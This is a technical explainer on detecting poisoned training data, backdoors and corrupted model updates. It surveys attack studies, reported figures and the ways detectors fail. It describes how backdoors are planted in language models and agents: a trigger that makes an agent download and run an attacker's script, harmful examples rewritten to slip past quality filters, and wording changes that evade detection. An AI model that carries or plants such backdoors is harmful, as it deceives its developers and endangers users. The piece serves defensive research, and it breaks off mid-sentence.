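# Detecting poisoned training data and models with threat scores, drift bounds and multi-session evidence checks

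## What poisoning is and what a detector has to decide

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data: the text or images it trained on, the corrections people gave it and, in some products, the notes it keeps from earlier conversations. Poisoning means deliberately corrupting what the system learns from. An attacker can plant training examples, submit altered parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) or add false entries to the system's memory, so that it learns something its developer never intended. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

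The current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts as poisoning only what happens during training. It classifies planting text for a finished system to read while it runs as indirect prompt injection. This distinction is hard to maintain for an assistant with a lasting memory, since a false note written on Monday changes Friday's answers much as a bad training example would. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks on an agent's long-term memory alongside the poisoning of fine-tuning data, and this wider usage is more practical for detection.

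### Three aims

A company might have an assistant that helps its staff with purchasing. The assistant keeps notes between conversations, and the company retrains it once a month on exchanges that staff rated highly. Attackers could have quite different goals in corrupting it.

One is general damage, which NIST calls availability poisoning, where the assistant gets worse at everything until people give up on it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to do this to commercial chatbots. In an early example from 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. This kind of damage usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, because accuracy has to fall a long way before the attack achieves anything.

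A targeted error is narrower. The assistant gives the wrong bank account for one supplier but does everything else well, so its overall accuracy hardly changes. ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* describes a roughly similar experiment, in which replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat harmful medical errors. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against and cite an impossibility result for attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs.

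A model with a backdoor behaves badly only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The purchasing assistant might approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase. Testers who do not know the phrase see a normal system. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model of the same size.

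NIST classes both targeted errors and backdoors as integrity violations. It describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, because someone has to deliver the trigger. That requirement has since weakened, because a trigger can be something that occurs in normal use. Hu and colleagues tested one such trigger, any file path containing a certain company's name, which would appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help.

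### Where poison gets in

Large language models first learn to predict text scraped from the public web, a stage called pretraining. Anyone can post to the web, though most of what people post never reaches a training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that a planted page comment has a 0.13% chance of surviving into the finished corpus. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to post on about 190,000 pages (250 divided by 0.0013), which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The defender has the full text and web address of every document, and can check a published cryptographic hash to confirm that a page has not changed since the dataset's provider collected it. But the defender doesn't know who wrote a document or why, and nobody can read the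 whole corpus.

Real attempts are hard to confirm for the same reason. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes how the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, tried to steer AI models through public text. It reports that popular chatbots later cited the network's domains. Chatbots can cite pages they fetch while answering, so these citations do not establish that any model absorbed the material in training.

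Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses a much smaller set of worked examples to turn the raw model into an assistant. The defender can often inspect each example and usually has a record of who supplied it. But a poisoned example can look reasonable, and developers often gather this data from many people.

User feedback is even more exposed, because the attacker can watch the product and respond to it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and the company took it down within a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues note that in these cases the attackers crafted their poison after the product's release and relied on the product to keep updating. The operator of the purchasing assistant can see each rating, the account behind it and when it arrived, but has to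 infer whether the person meant it honestly.

Some developers never see the training data. In federated learning, many contributors train copies of a model on their own machines and send a server only their updates, which are the changes to the model's parameters. The server can compare the updates with one another or test the combined model, but it can't inspect the training examples.

An agent's memory gives the defender the richest record: the text of each entry, the session it came from and every later time the agent retrieved it. But the defender has little time to use that record, because a poisoned entry can affect the next conversation, while a poisoned training example has no effect until the next training run.

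### Three families of detection

The most direct approach gives every item x a threat score s(x) and sets the item aside if s(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold. Suppose the purchasing assistant is about to store the note "this supplier has changed banks, pay the new account". The note might score high because it concerns payments, arrived in a forwarded email and contradicts an older note. A detector can score training examples and contributors' updates in the same way. However, the attacker writes the items and can aim for a low score. When Hu and colleagues compared poison written as imitation chat transcripts with poison written as ordinary-looking technical prose, the prose was harder to filter and far more effective (a success rate of 92.7% against 3.2% in their strongest setting).

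A drift bound limits how far new data can move the system, regardless of what each item looks like. If the company allows each monthly retraining to shift the assistant's parameters by at most a distance δ, one month of poisoned data can't move them further, however cleverly the attacker wrote it. But an attacker can spread the poison over n months, and small shifts in the same direction can add up to nδ. The bound also slows learning from legitimate data. Suppliers sometimes change banks, for example, and a detector that tracks these shifts has to distinguish such concept drift from an attack.

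The remaining family of methods requires evidence from several sessions before a change takes effect. The assistant would quarantine the new account number, so that it could not affect any payment, until a different employee confirmed it in a different session using a different source. The requirement for a different source matters most, because three employees could confirm the number in three sessions after all receiving the same forged email. An attacker can also open many false accounts to imitate independent people (a Sybil attack), so counting sessions is of little use without some record of provenance.

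### How little poison is enough

How good these methods have to be depends on how much poison an attacker needs. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that attackers poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an implausible amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of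 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was no more resistant than the smallest, although it had read over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

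Gibberish is a nearly harmless payload, which the team chose partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic, in its summary, limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that commercial models go through, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. In a side experiment with a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also tested a harmful payload in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

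Work from 2026 supports the importance of the number of poisoned examples but casts doubt on any single threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter agent. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up close to half of the training set, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the share of poison. However, the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weaker test of the "count, not share" claim than the earlier study, which had a hundredfold range. *SilentCall* also found that when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the behaviour starts to appear without its trigger, which gives ordinary testing a chance of catching it.

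Hu and colleagues tested whether a harmful payload planted during pretraining persists through later training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. With poison at 0.1% of the corpus, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts containing the file-path trigger. With a trigger made of rare characters, the rate was 10.5%. Success rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest with the file-path trigger, which is a bad sign for even larger models.

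A share of 0.1%, however, was about half a million documents in this setup, far more than 250. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the success rate was 1.4%, and that figure comes from a single training run that used only the weaker, rare-character trigger. Nobody has reported results for 2,500 documents with the file-path trigger. So 250 is a reasonable planning figure for the simplest backdoors, but the number needed for a dangerous one is still unknown. It may be much larger, and it probably depends on the trigger as much as on the payload.

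### Two errors and a base rate

A detector can miss poison or flag something clean. Its true-positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so a defender who wants to miss less poison has to accept more false alarms.

Neither rate gives the chance that a flagged item is really poisoned. That also depends on the base rate π, the share of all items that are poisoned:

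share of flags that are right = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Take 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 10 million, and a detector with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags about 248 of the poisoned documents. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,750 clean ones, which is about 100,000. Only about 0.25% of the flags are right, or one in 400. The same detector looks completely different in other places:

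| Setting | Clean items | Poisoned items | Poison flagged | Clean items flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | 9,999,750 | 250 | 248 | 99,998 | 0.25% |
| Large fine-tuning set | 99,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| Small fine-tuning set, with sizes as in *SilentCall* | 3,181 | 1,000 | 990 | 32 | 97% |

How much the 0.25% matters depends on what happens to flagged documents. If people have to read them all at two minutes each, it will take over 3,300 hours. Using the flags to accuse a contributor or suspend an account would be indefensible at 0.25%. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 40,000 with no loss of true positives.

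Automatically deleting everything flagged removes 1% of the corpus and leaves two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. For 250 to remain, the attacker would have to get about 25,000 into the corpus. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall (the true-positive rate). That seems too strict for exactly 250 gibberish documents, since catching 60% would leave only 100. Their worry is better founded against an adaptive attacker, who knows the filter and writes poison that it misses, because the 99% recall then no longer holds. The deleted 1% will also probably contain a disproportionate share of unusual but honest text, such as code, dialect and specialist jargon.

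Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is a single number that doesn't depend on choosing one threshold. It is the chance that a random poisoned item scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means that poisoned items almost always score as less suspicious than clean ones, which can happen if the score rises with clumsy wording and the attacker writes better than the average web page.

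Most of that area lies at false-positive rates too high for screening a web corpus. A detector that scores half of the poison above every clean document and cannot tell the other half from clean text has an AUROC of 0.75 (half of 1 plus half of 0.5). A second detector that scores every poisoned document above 95% of the clean ones and below the remaining 5% has an AUROC of 0.95. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 40,000, the first catches half of the poison and the second catches none. The second has to flag 5% of the clean corpus, or half a million documents, before it catches any. A defender choosing between them needs the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate they can tolerate, and has to take false positives into account when setting the threshold.

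## Scoring training examples before the model learns from them

A threshold helps only if poisoned examples score higher than clean ones. Researchers have based scores on how surprising the text is, how hard it is for a model to learn, where it falls relative to the other examples, and how another language model rates it. Each score depends on an assumption about how poisoned data differs from clean data. If the assumption is wrong, the poison gets through, and several attacks published in 2026 got through without targeting any particular filter.

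### Perplexity and training loss

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. The defender takes a separate model, feeds it an example x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, and computes

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The filter flags the examples with the highest values, on the assumption that poison contains odd text. That was reasonable for early text backdoors, which often used rare tokens or random characters as triggers, and Cui and colleagues used perplexity in 2022 to measure how fluent poisoned text was. The gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues should stand out for the same reason.

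Training loss applies a similar calculation to the answer alone. For an instruction x and an answer y of m tokens,

loss(x, y) = −(1/m) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

but here p comes from the model that the developer is fine-tuning. In 2023 Wan and colleagues used this score to discard high-loss examples. The assumption is that a poisoned answer is usually a wrong answer, which the model finds hard to fit. The score requires a trial run, in which the developer trains on the suspect data, discards the worst examples and trains again from the start.

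Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested both filters on poison hidden in data that developers have a reason to adopt because it raises a model's score on a public benchmark. They fine-tuned two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on three tasks, with poison making up 2% to 10% of the data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, changing how the answer options were labelled made the model choose the first option. On TweetEval, a tweet sentiment test, the model learned to call any text about AI negative. On FalseReject, which tests whether models refuse harmless questions on sensitive topics, it learned to refuse questions about preventing self-harm or overdoses. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and attack scenario, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs. Wu and colleagues ran each combination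 only once.

The test of the filters used the poisoned examples and an equal number of clean ones, and allowed a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The perplexity scores came from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poison | AUROC of high perplexity | Poison caught by perplexity | AUROC of high loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.80% | 0.029 |
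| TweetEval | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% | 0.000 |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% | 0.000 |

Flagging examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poison, so the perplexity filter did worse than chance on all three tasks. The reason is fairly clear for TweetEval, where the poisoned texts about AI were machine-generated, while real tweets are full of slang and fragments that GPT-2 predicts badly. Part of the perplexity gap between them therefore reflects who wrote the text rather than whether it was poisoned.

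The loss results probably have a different cause. Wu and colleagues measured loss after two full passes through the poisoned data, by which time the model had learned the backdoor. Labeling all text about AI as negative is much simpler than judging the sentiment of an arbitrary tweet, so the model became more confident about the poisoned answers than the clean ones.

### When a score points the wrong way

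An AUROC of 0.029 means that the score separates the two groups very well but ranks them in the wrong order. Flagging low values instead would change the AUROC to 1 minus the old value (ignoring ties), because every pair that was in the wrong order would now be in the right one. Low loss would have an AUROC of 0.971 on MMLU and about 1 on the other two tasks. Low perplexity would reach 0.902 on TweetEval and 0.916 on FalseReject, but only 0.586 on MMLU. Wu and colleagues remark that filtering in the opposite direction may help.

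The researchers knew which examples they had poisoned, so they could see whether those examples scored higher or lower than clean ones. A defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned, and the direction depends on the attacker's choices. For example, random characters raise perplexity, while fluent machine-written prose lowers it. The direction of the loss score probably also changes during training, since a deliberately wrong answer should have a high loss before the model learns it and a low one afterwards. At some point in between, the loss score would not help the defender distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones.

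The same thing happens with more elaborate measures. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned collections of captioned images. One of its measures is the gap between how well an example fits its nearest neighbours as an image and how well it fits them as text. For an attack called Shadowcast, 70% of the poisoned examples had a larger gap than 95% of the clean ones. For another, MP-Nav, none did, and the typical poisoned example had a far smaller gap than the typical clean one. Both attacks teach a model to mistake one concept for another, so a defender who knew the general type of attack still would not have known whether to flag large gaps or small ones.

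A defender can flag examples at both ends of the score range, allowing false positives on 2.5% of the clean data at each end. On TweetEval and FalseReject, this would have caught at least 98% of the poison with loss as the score, because an AUROC that rounds to 0.000 means that almost no clean examples scored below the poisoned ones. This seems a sensible default when a trial training run is practical. But the low end also contains short, formulaic answers that should be easy to predict, and an attacker who expects the check can design poison that scores in the middle.

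Rewriting the data is an alternative to scoring it. Wu and colleagues had three commercial language models paraphrase poisoned MMLU questions. This removed all the rare-token triggers and left invisible characters in at most 0.8% of examples, but the changed option labels survived in every case and the AI topic in at least 99.58%. These last two triggers still worked over 99% of the time in models trained on the paraphrased data. Paraphrasing therefore removes roughly the same kind of poison that perplexity can find, but leaves triggers that are part of the question's meaning or format.

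### Distance, clusters and spectra

Other scores depend on where an example sits among the rest. An encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar lists. The defender can then measure each example's distance from the average embedding, or its mean distance from its k nearest neighbours:

d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖e(x) − e(xⱼ)‖

where e(x) is the embedding of x and the sum runs over those k neighbours. A high value means that the example is isolated. This assumes that poison is rare and unlike everything else. An honest example on an unusual subject is also isolated, though, and a batch of near-identical poisoned examples can score low because they are one another's neighbours.

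Two methods from 2018 look for batches of poisoned examples. Both use activations, the internal numbers that a model computes while processing an example, so they need a model already trained on the suspect data. Chen and colleagues designed the first, activation clustering, for classifiers. Suppose an attacker puts a small sticker on pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. The model can then predict "speed limit" from either the look of the sign or the sticker, and the activations for that label may fall into two groups. The defender records the activations from the last layer before the output, sorts them by label, compresses them to a few dimensions and uses a clustering algorithm to split each label's examples in two. If one group is much smaller than the other or clearly separate from it, the defender inspects or removes that group.

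The algorithm always returns two groups, even when none of the data is poisoned, so detection depends on that final check. The method also assumes that the poisoned examples are a noticeable minority of those with one label. Training data for an assistant that writes free text has no such labels, so a developer would have to group the examples by something else, such as task or topic.

Spectral signatures, which Tran and colleagues introduced in the same year, give each example a score instead. The defender collects the activations h₁ to hₙ for one label, subtracts their mean μ and finds the direction v in which they vary most (the top singular vector of the centred data). The score of example i is

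s(i) = ( v · (hᵢ − μ) )²

which is its squared distance from the mean along that direction. The defender removes the highest scores, usually somewhat more of them than the suspected amount of poison, and retrains. The idea is that a group of examples sharing a trigger pulls the data out in one direction, and that this pull is strong enough to make it the direction of greatest variance.

Take 100 examples, of which 95 are clean, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The other 5 are poisoned, and for simplicity all of them sit exactly 6 units out in one direction. The overall mean in that direction is then 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, and the variance is

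0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 2.66

This is far above the variance of about 1 in the other directions, so v points towards the poison. Each poisoned example is 5.7 from the mean and scores 32.5, compared with an average of about 1.1 for clean ones. The separation quickly disappears as the shift gets smaller:

| Shift of the poison | Variance in that direction | Score of a poisoned example | Average score of a clean example |
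|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.66 | 32.5 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 8.1 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

With a shift of 1, the variance gives a defender no reason to examine that direction. Even if the defender did, the poison would score slightly lower than the average clean example.

Real data would also be harder for the method than this example. Activations often have hundreds of dimensions or more, and a limited sample will by chance vary more in some directions than in others. With 100 clean examples in 100 dimensions, the most variable direction would typically have a variance of nearly 4, which is larger than the 2.66 caused by the poison. The method needs many more examples than dimensions, or a very strong shift.

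It also needs a fairly large share of the data to be poisoned. The poison adds variance of about ε × shift², where ε is the poisoned share. If 250 documents in a corpus of 10 million are poisoned, a shift of 6 adds less than 0.001 to the variance. The shift would have to be about 260 to match the effect in the example.

Later work estimated the spread of the clean data more robustly, but attackers adapted. Li, Xiao and colleagues cite attacks from 2020 and 2023 that keep the backdoor while making the activations of poisoned examples resemble those of clean ones. These attacks effectively create the case in the bottom row of the table.

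### Filters and a language-model judge on crowdsourced data

More recent detectors learn what normal text looks like. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested three. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text and scores how badly an example matches them. DATE trains a model on artificial tasks about the words and sequences in the data. SIK converts embeddings into a sparser form in which outliers should be easier to isolate.

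The poison in this study is unusual because it is designed to make a model leak other people's training data. The attacker contributes ordinary mathematics questions with answers, along with exchanges in which someone asks for a question on a certain topic and receives one. A model fine-tuned on these becomes more likely to produce questions, including ones that other contributors wrote. With 50 poisoned examples, the attacker could recover 8.84% of other people's questions almost word for word from a 14-billion-parameter model, up from 2.38%.

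For the detection test, Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones. They ran each detector on the instructions, on the responses and on both together, removed duplicate texts and flagged the most anomalous 2%. They also had a language model judge each instruction-response pair on task relevance, responsiveness, safety, privacy and respect for the system's safeguards. The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of poisoned examples flagged). F1 ranges from 0 for a detector that finds no poisoned examples to 1 for a perfect one.

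| Filter | Instructions only | Responses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0.000 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SIK | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 0.024 |

Half of the ten configurations found no poisoned examples. The best, CVDD on responses, found 38.8% of them, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. In the case above, 50 poisoned examples were enough to more than triple the leakage, so an attack could still succeed with the examples CVDD missed.

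DATE has a recall of 40% and a precision of only 2% on instructions. Since it flagged 2% of the texts, these figures imply that only about one distinct instruction in a thousand was poisoned, although poison made up about 2% of the original mixture. This is probably because the attacker's requests follow a fixed template, and most of them disappeared when Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates. The repetition may have been the best clue to the poisoning. Counting repeated instructions before removing them would take very little compute, but the study did not test this, and an attacker could respond by varying the wording.

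The judge found 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and 1.7% of its flags were correct, about what random flagging would achieve. Its criteria were sensible, but a request for a practice question followed by a practice question meets all of them. The harm comes from the combined effect of many such exchanges on a model during training, which a judge that reads one pair at a time cannot detect. A judge given a description of this attack might do better, but the defender would first have to know about the attack.

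### High quality does not mean safe

Many developers already use language models to score their data for quality, and keep only the best part of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, tested whether this also removes poison. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 ordinary ones, used a scoring model called DataMan to discard the lowest-rated share, and fine-tuned three chat models on the rest. The poison was meant to weaken the models' refusal of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini rated the models' answers to 330 such requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the results for Llama2-7B-Chat, which scored 1.13 before any fine-tuning:

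| Poison | Kept after discarding 10% of the data | Kept after discarding 50% | Kept after discarding 90% | Harm score after discarding 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 30% | 6% | 0% | 1.87 |
| Harmless-looking examples chosen for their effect (Self-Inf-N) | 98% | 83% | 39% | 2.05 |
| Harmful examples rewritten to score well | 100% | 100% | 91% | 3.30 |

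Quality scoring works well against openly harmful text, which tends to get low ratings. The scores of harmless-looking poison overlap with those of ordinary data, so the filter can remove the poison only by also discarding a lot of good data. For the last row, the attackers had a language model repeatedly rewrite harmful examples. They kept versions that DataMan rated highly and that still pushed the parameters of the model being trained in roughly the same direction as harmful training data.

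Strict filtering can backfire against this kind of poison. The poison started as 5% of the mixture, but after a 90% cut, 91 of the roughly 200 remaining examples were poisoned. Llama2's harm score rose from 2.55 without filtering to 3.30 with it, while the score for clean data fell from 2.25 to 1.65, so the damage attributable to the poison grew from 0.30 to 1.65 points. The other two models' scores changed very little after the 90% cut, staying near 4.0 and 3.4. The poison also survived filtering by two other quality scorers better than openly harmful examples did, although the attackers had optimised it only against DataMan.

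Rewriting harmless examples in the same way was much less effective. After a 90% cut, these examples raised the harm score by about 0.6 points over clean data on two of the models and not at all on the third. The strongest result therefore depends on starting from harmful material, some of which a separate content filter might still recognise, although Li, Chen and colleagues report that the rewriting also makes the text look less harmful to moderation tools.

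A defender could use the attackers' measure to score each example by how closely its effect on the model's parameters resembles that of known harmful data. But this requires examples of the harm in question, and an example that teaches the model a false bank account number or a preference for one supplier would not resemble the known harmful data.

### Poison without a trigger

Some poison has no trigger phrase to search for. In *PoisonForge* (2026), Sun, Suri and colleagues made models insert a chosen kind of content whenever they performed a certain task. The purchasing assistant, if poisoned this way, might mention the same supplier in every market summary. The researchers added 10 poisoned examples from a creative-writing task, such as writing a poem from a title, to 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks. The poisoned answers mentioned a particular year, animal, place or person, or different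 members of a category such as Central American countries.

They tested 12 models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. On the poem task, the unwanted content appeared in 38.8% of outputs on average, and 11 of the 12 models produced it in over 70% of outputs under their most vulnerable settings. On unrelated tasks, it appeared in 0.47% of outputs. Standard benchmark scores differed from the original models' by an average of one percentage point, so ordinary testing would not reveal the attack.

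Sun and colleagues tested no detectors, but their design suggests how the scores above would perform. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned answers and another model picked the most natural version, so the answers are unlikely to have high perplexity. A search for repeated words might find a single name, especially as the fixed words appeared in capitals, but it would be less useful against a category such as years. In that version, the ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, yet the trained models produced 39 on average, and 82% of the years in their outputs had never appeared in the poison.

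Embedding distance might detect poisoned examples better in this experiment than in practice. The attacker supplied every example of the targeted task, so the dataset had only ten poems among a thousand examples of other tasks. A real dataset could contain hundreds of clean poems, which would hide the poisoned ones but might also dilute their effect.

Attack success depended heavily on the training method. It averaged 43.1% with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, but only 4.7% when the developer updated the whole model. Computing the loss over the instructions as well as the answers also cut average success, from 38.6% to 17.7%. The same ten examples can therefore be dangerous to one developer and nearly harmless to another, but a score based only on the text will be the same for both.

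Of the design choices in this task, repetition increased the attack's success the most. Success roughly doubled when each poisoned example mentioned the chosen content five times instead of once. Whatever strengthens the attack may also leave a pattern across the dataset that a defender could detect.

### Agreement between several rankings

*TraceGuard* is an attempt to find that pattern. Its reasoning is that each poisoned example can look ordinary, but together the examples have to push the model towards the same behaviour, and this tends to create unusual relationships between them. The method works on image-text pairs and uses CLIP, an existing model that embeds images and text in a shared space, so the defender doesn't have to train anything on the suspect data. It computes six features for each pair:

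- Neighbour support, which counts as two features. The method finds the ten most similar images and measures how well the pair's text matches theirs, then does the same starting from the text. Low values are suspicious.
- Neighbour disagreement. Moving to similar images and then to similar texts should lead to roughly the same examples as moving in the opposite order. A large difference is suspicious.
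- The support gap described earlier, with large gaps counted as suspicious.
- Phrase frequency, the share of the dataset that contains the pair's most common phrase.
- Erasure gain, the largest improvement in the text's match with its image neighbours when the method deletes one phrase.

Since the features have different scales, the method converts each to a percentile and combines them into five rankings. It then counts how many rankings place each example in their top 10%. Poisoned examples should appear near the top of several rankings, while an unusual but harmless example may appear near the top of one.

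The method also has to set how much data to remove when the amount of poison is unknown. It uses the ranking whose top examples agree best with the other rankings and tests cut-offs from 1% to 70% of the data. For each share p, it computes a contrast c, the average count inside the cut minus the average count outside. It then selects the share with the highest value of p × (c − 2), as long as c is at least 1. Suppose the top 5% of examples appear in four rankings each and the rest appear in 0.32 on average. A 5% cut gives 0.05 × (3.68 − 2) = 0.084. A 2% cut gives 0.031 because it leaves out highly suspicious examples, and a 10% cut gives −0.016 because it includes too many ordinary ones.

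A refinement step then searches for phrases that are common among the suspects but rare elsewhere, and builds an alternative set from every example containing them. If no phrase stands out, it finds a sharp drop in a feature's values and sets the cutoff there. On MP-Nav, refinement and the final choice of set raised recall from 5.0% to 100% and lowered the share of clean data removed from 20.1% to 4.4%. Keeping the six features' rankings separate also helped. When Li, Xiao and colleagues averaged them into one ranking and removed the same number of examples, five attacks still had success rates between 24% and 100%, compared with at most 3.2% under the full method.

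They tested 19 attack configurations, covering models that match images to text, models that write about images, and two attacks adapted from image-only training. Averages over all 19 were:

| Filter | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC, which has a vision-language model check whether image and text agree | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIPScore, the similarity of image and text | 36.5% | 4.6% |
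| Detect-CLIP, based on how crowded an example's neighbourhood is | 7.4% | 3.8% |

Training on the examples TraceGuard kept left the attack's success measure at or below 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations. Even high recall can leave an attack intact, however. The filter removed 91% of the poison from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but success went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, removing all of the poison brought success down to 1.55%, so the missed 9% had been enough to sustain the attack.

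An attacker who knows the method can sometimes defeat it. Li, Xiao and colleagues tried changing the images, varying the wording, and doing both. Against BadCLIP++, an attack that uses an optimised visual trigger, varying the wording made no difference to detection. Changing the images and using four wordings cut recall to 1%, but the attack's success rate without a filter also fell from 87% to 8%. This fits the idea that poison has to leave a pattern to work, but the results for a third attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, do not. Using two wordings cut recall from 100% to 12.7% and did not clearly weaken the attack, which succeeded 34% of the time without a filter, compared with 26% for the original. After filtering, it succeeded 16.5% of the time instead of 1.6%. Results for this attack varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the fall in recall is too large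 to ignore.

Detection can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. With a different version of CLIP, recall on BadCLIP++ fell from 100% to 1%. When the researchers resampled the same attack at four poisoning rates below 5%, the method removed 10% of the data each time but caught no poison. It had caught all the poison in the main test, where the removal figures imply that only about 0.3% of the data was poisoned. The result evidently depends heavily on what else is in the dataset.

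If no cut-off qualifies, the selection rule falls back on the smallest one, so even a dataset with no poison loses data. Li, Xiao and colleagues found that the method removed 5% to 10% of clean datasets from a single source and 20% of a clean mixture of four sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another. An option to remove nothing would help only if the contrast were reliably lower in clean data, but the mixture results suggest that ordinary differences between sources can look much like an attack.

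## Scoring model updates from contributors and live sessions

In federated learning, the defender never receives the training examples, so it can't compare them with one another. Suppose ten companies use the purchasing assistant and want to improve it together, but none will share its invoices. A central server sends all ten the current model w. Company i trains its copy on its own data, gets wᵢ and returns only the update gᵢ = wᵢ − w. The server combines the ten updates into one update g, changes the shared model to w + ηg (where η sets the size of the step) and starts the next round. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard in roughly this way, but because there are so many phones, the server picks only a small selection each round.

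The usual way to combine updates is federated averaging, which weights contributors by how much data they have:

g = Σ (|Dᵢ| / N) gᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the number of examples contributor i holds and N is the total. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one dishonest contributor can control the result of every weighted average. For example, if ten companies hold equal numbers of examples and nine send 1.0 for some parameter, the tenth can make the average −5 by sending −59.

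So the server has to judge each update with little information. An update is a list of millions or billions of numbers, and asking to see the examples behind it would defeat the purpose of the arrangement. Updates from honest contributors also differ, since a company that buys steel will push the model in a different direction from one that buys flowers.

### Comparing updates with each other or with a reference

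Krum, the method that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours:

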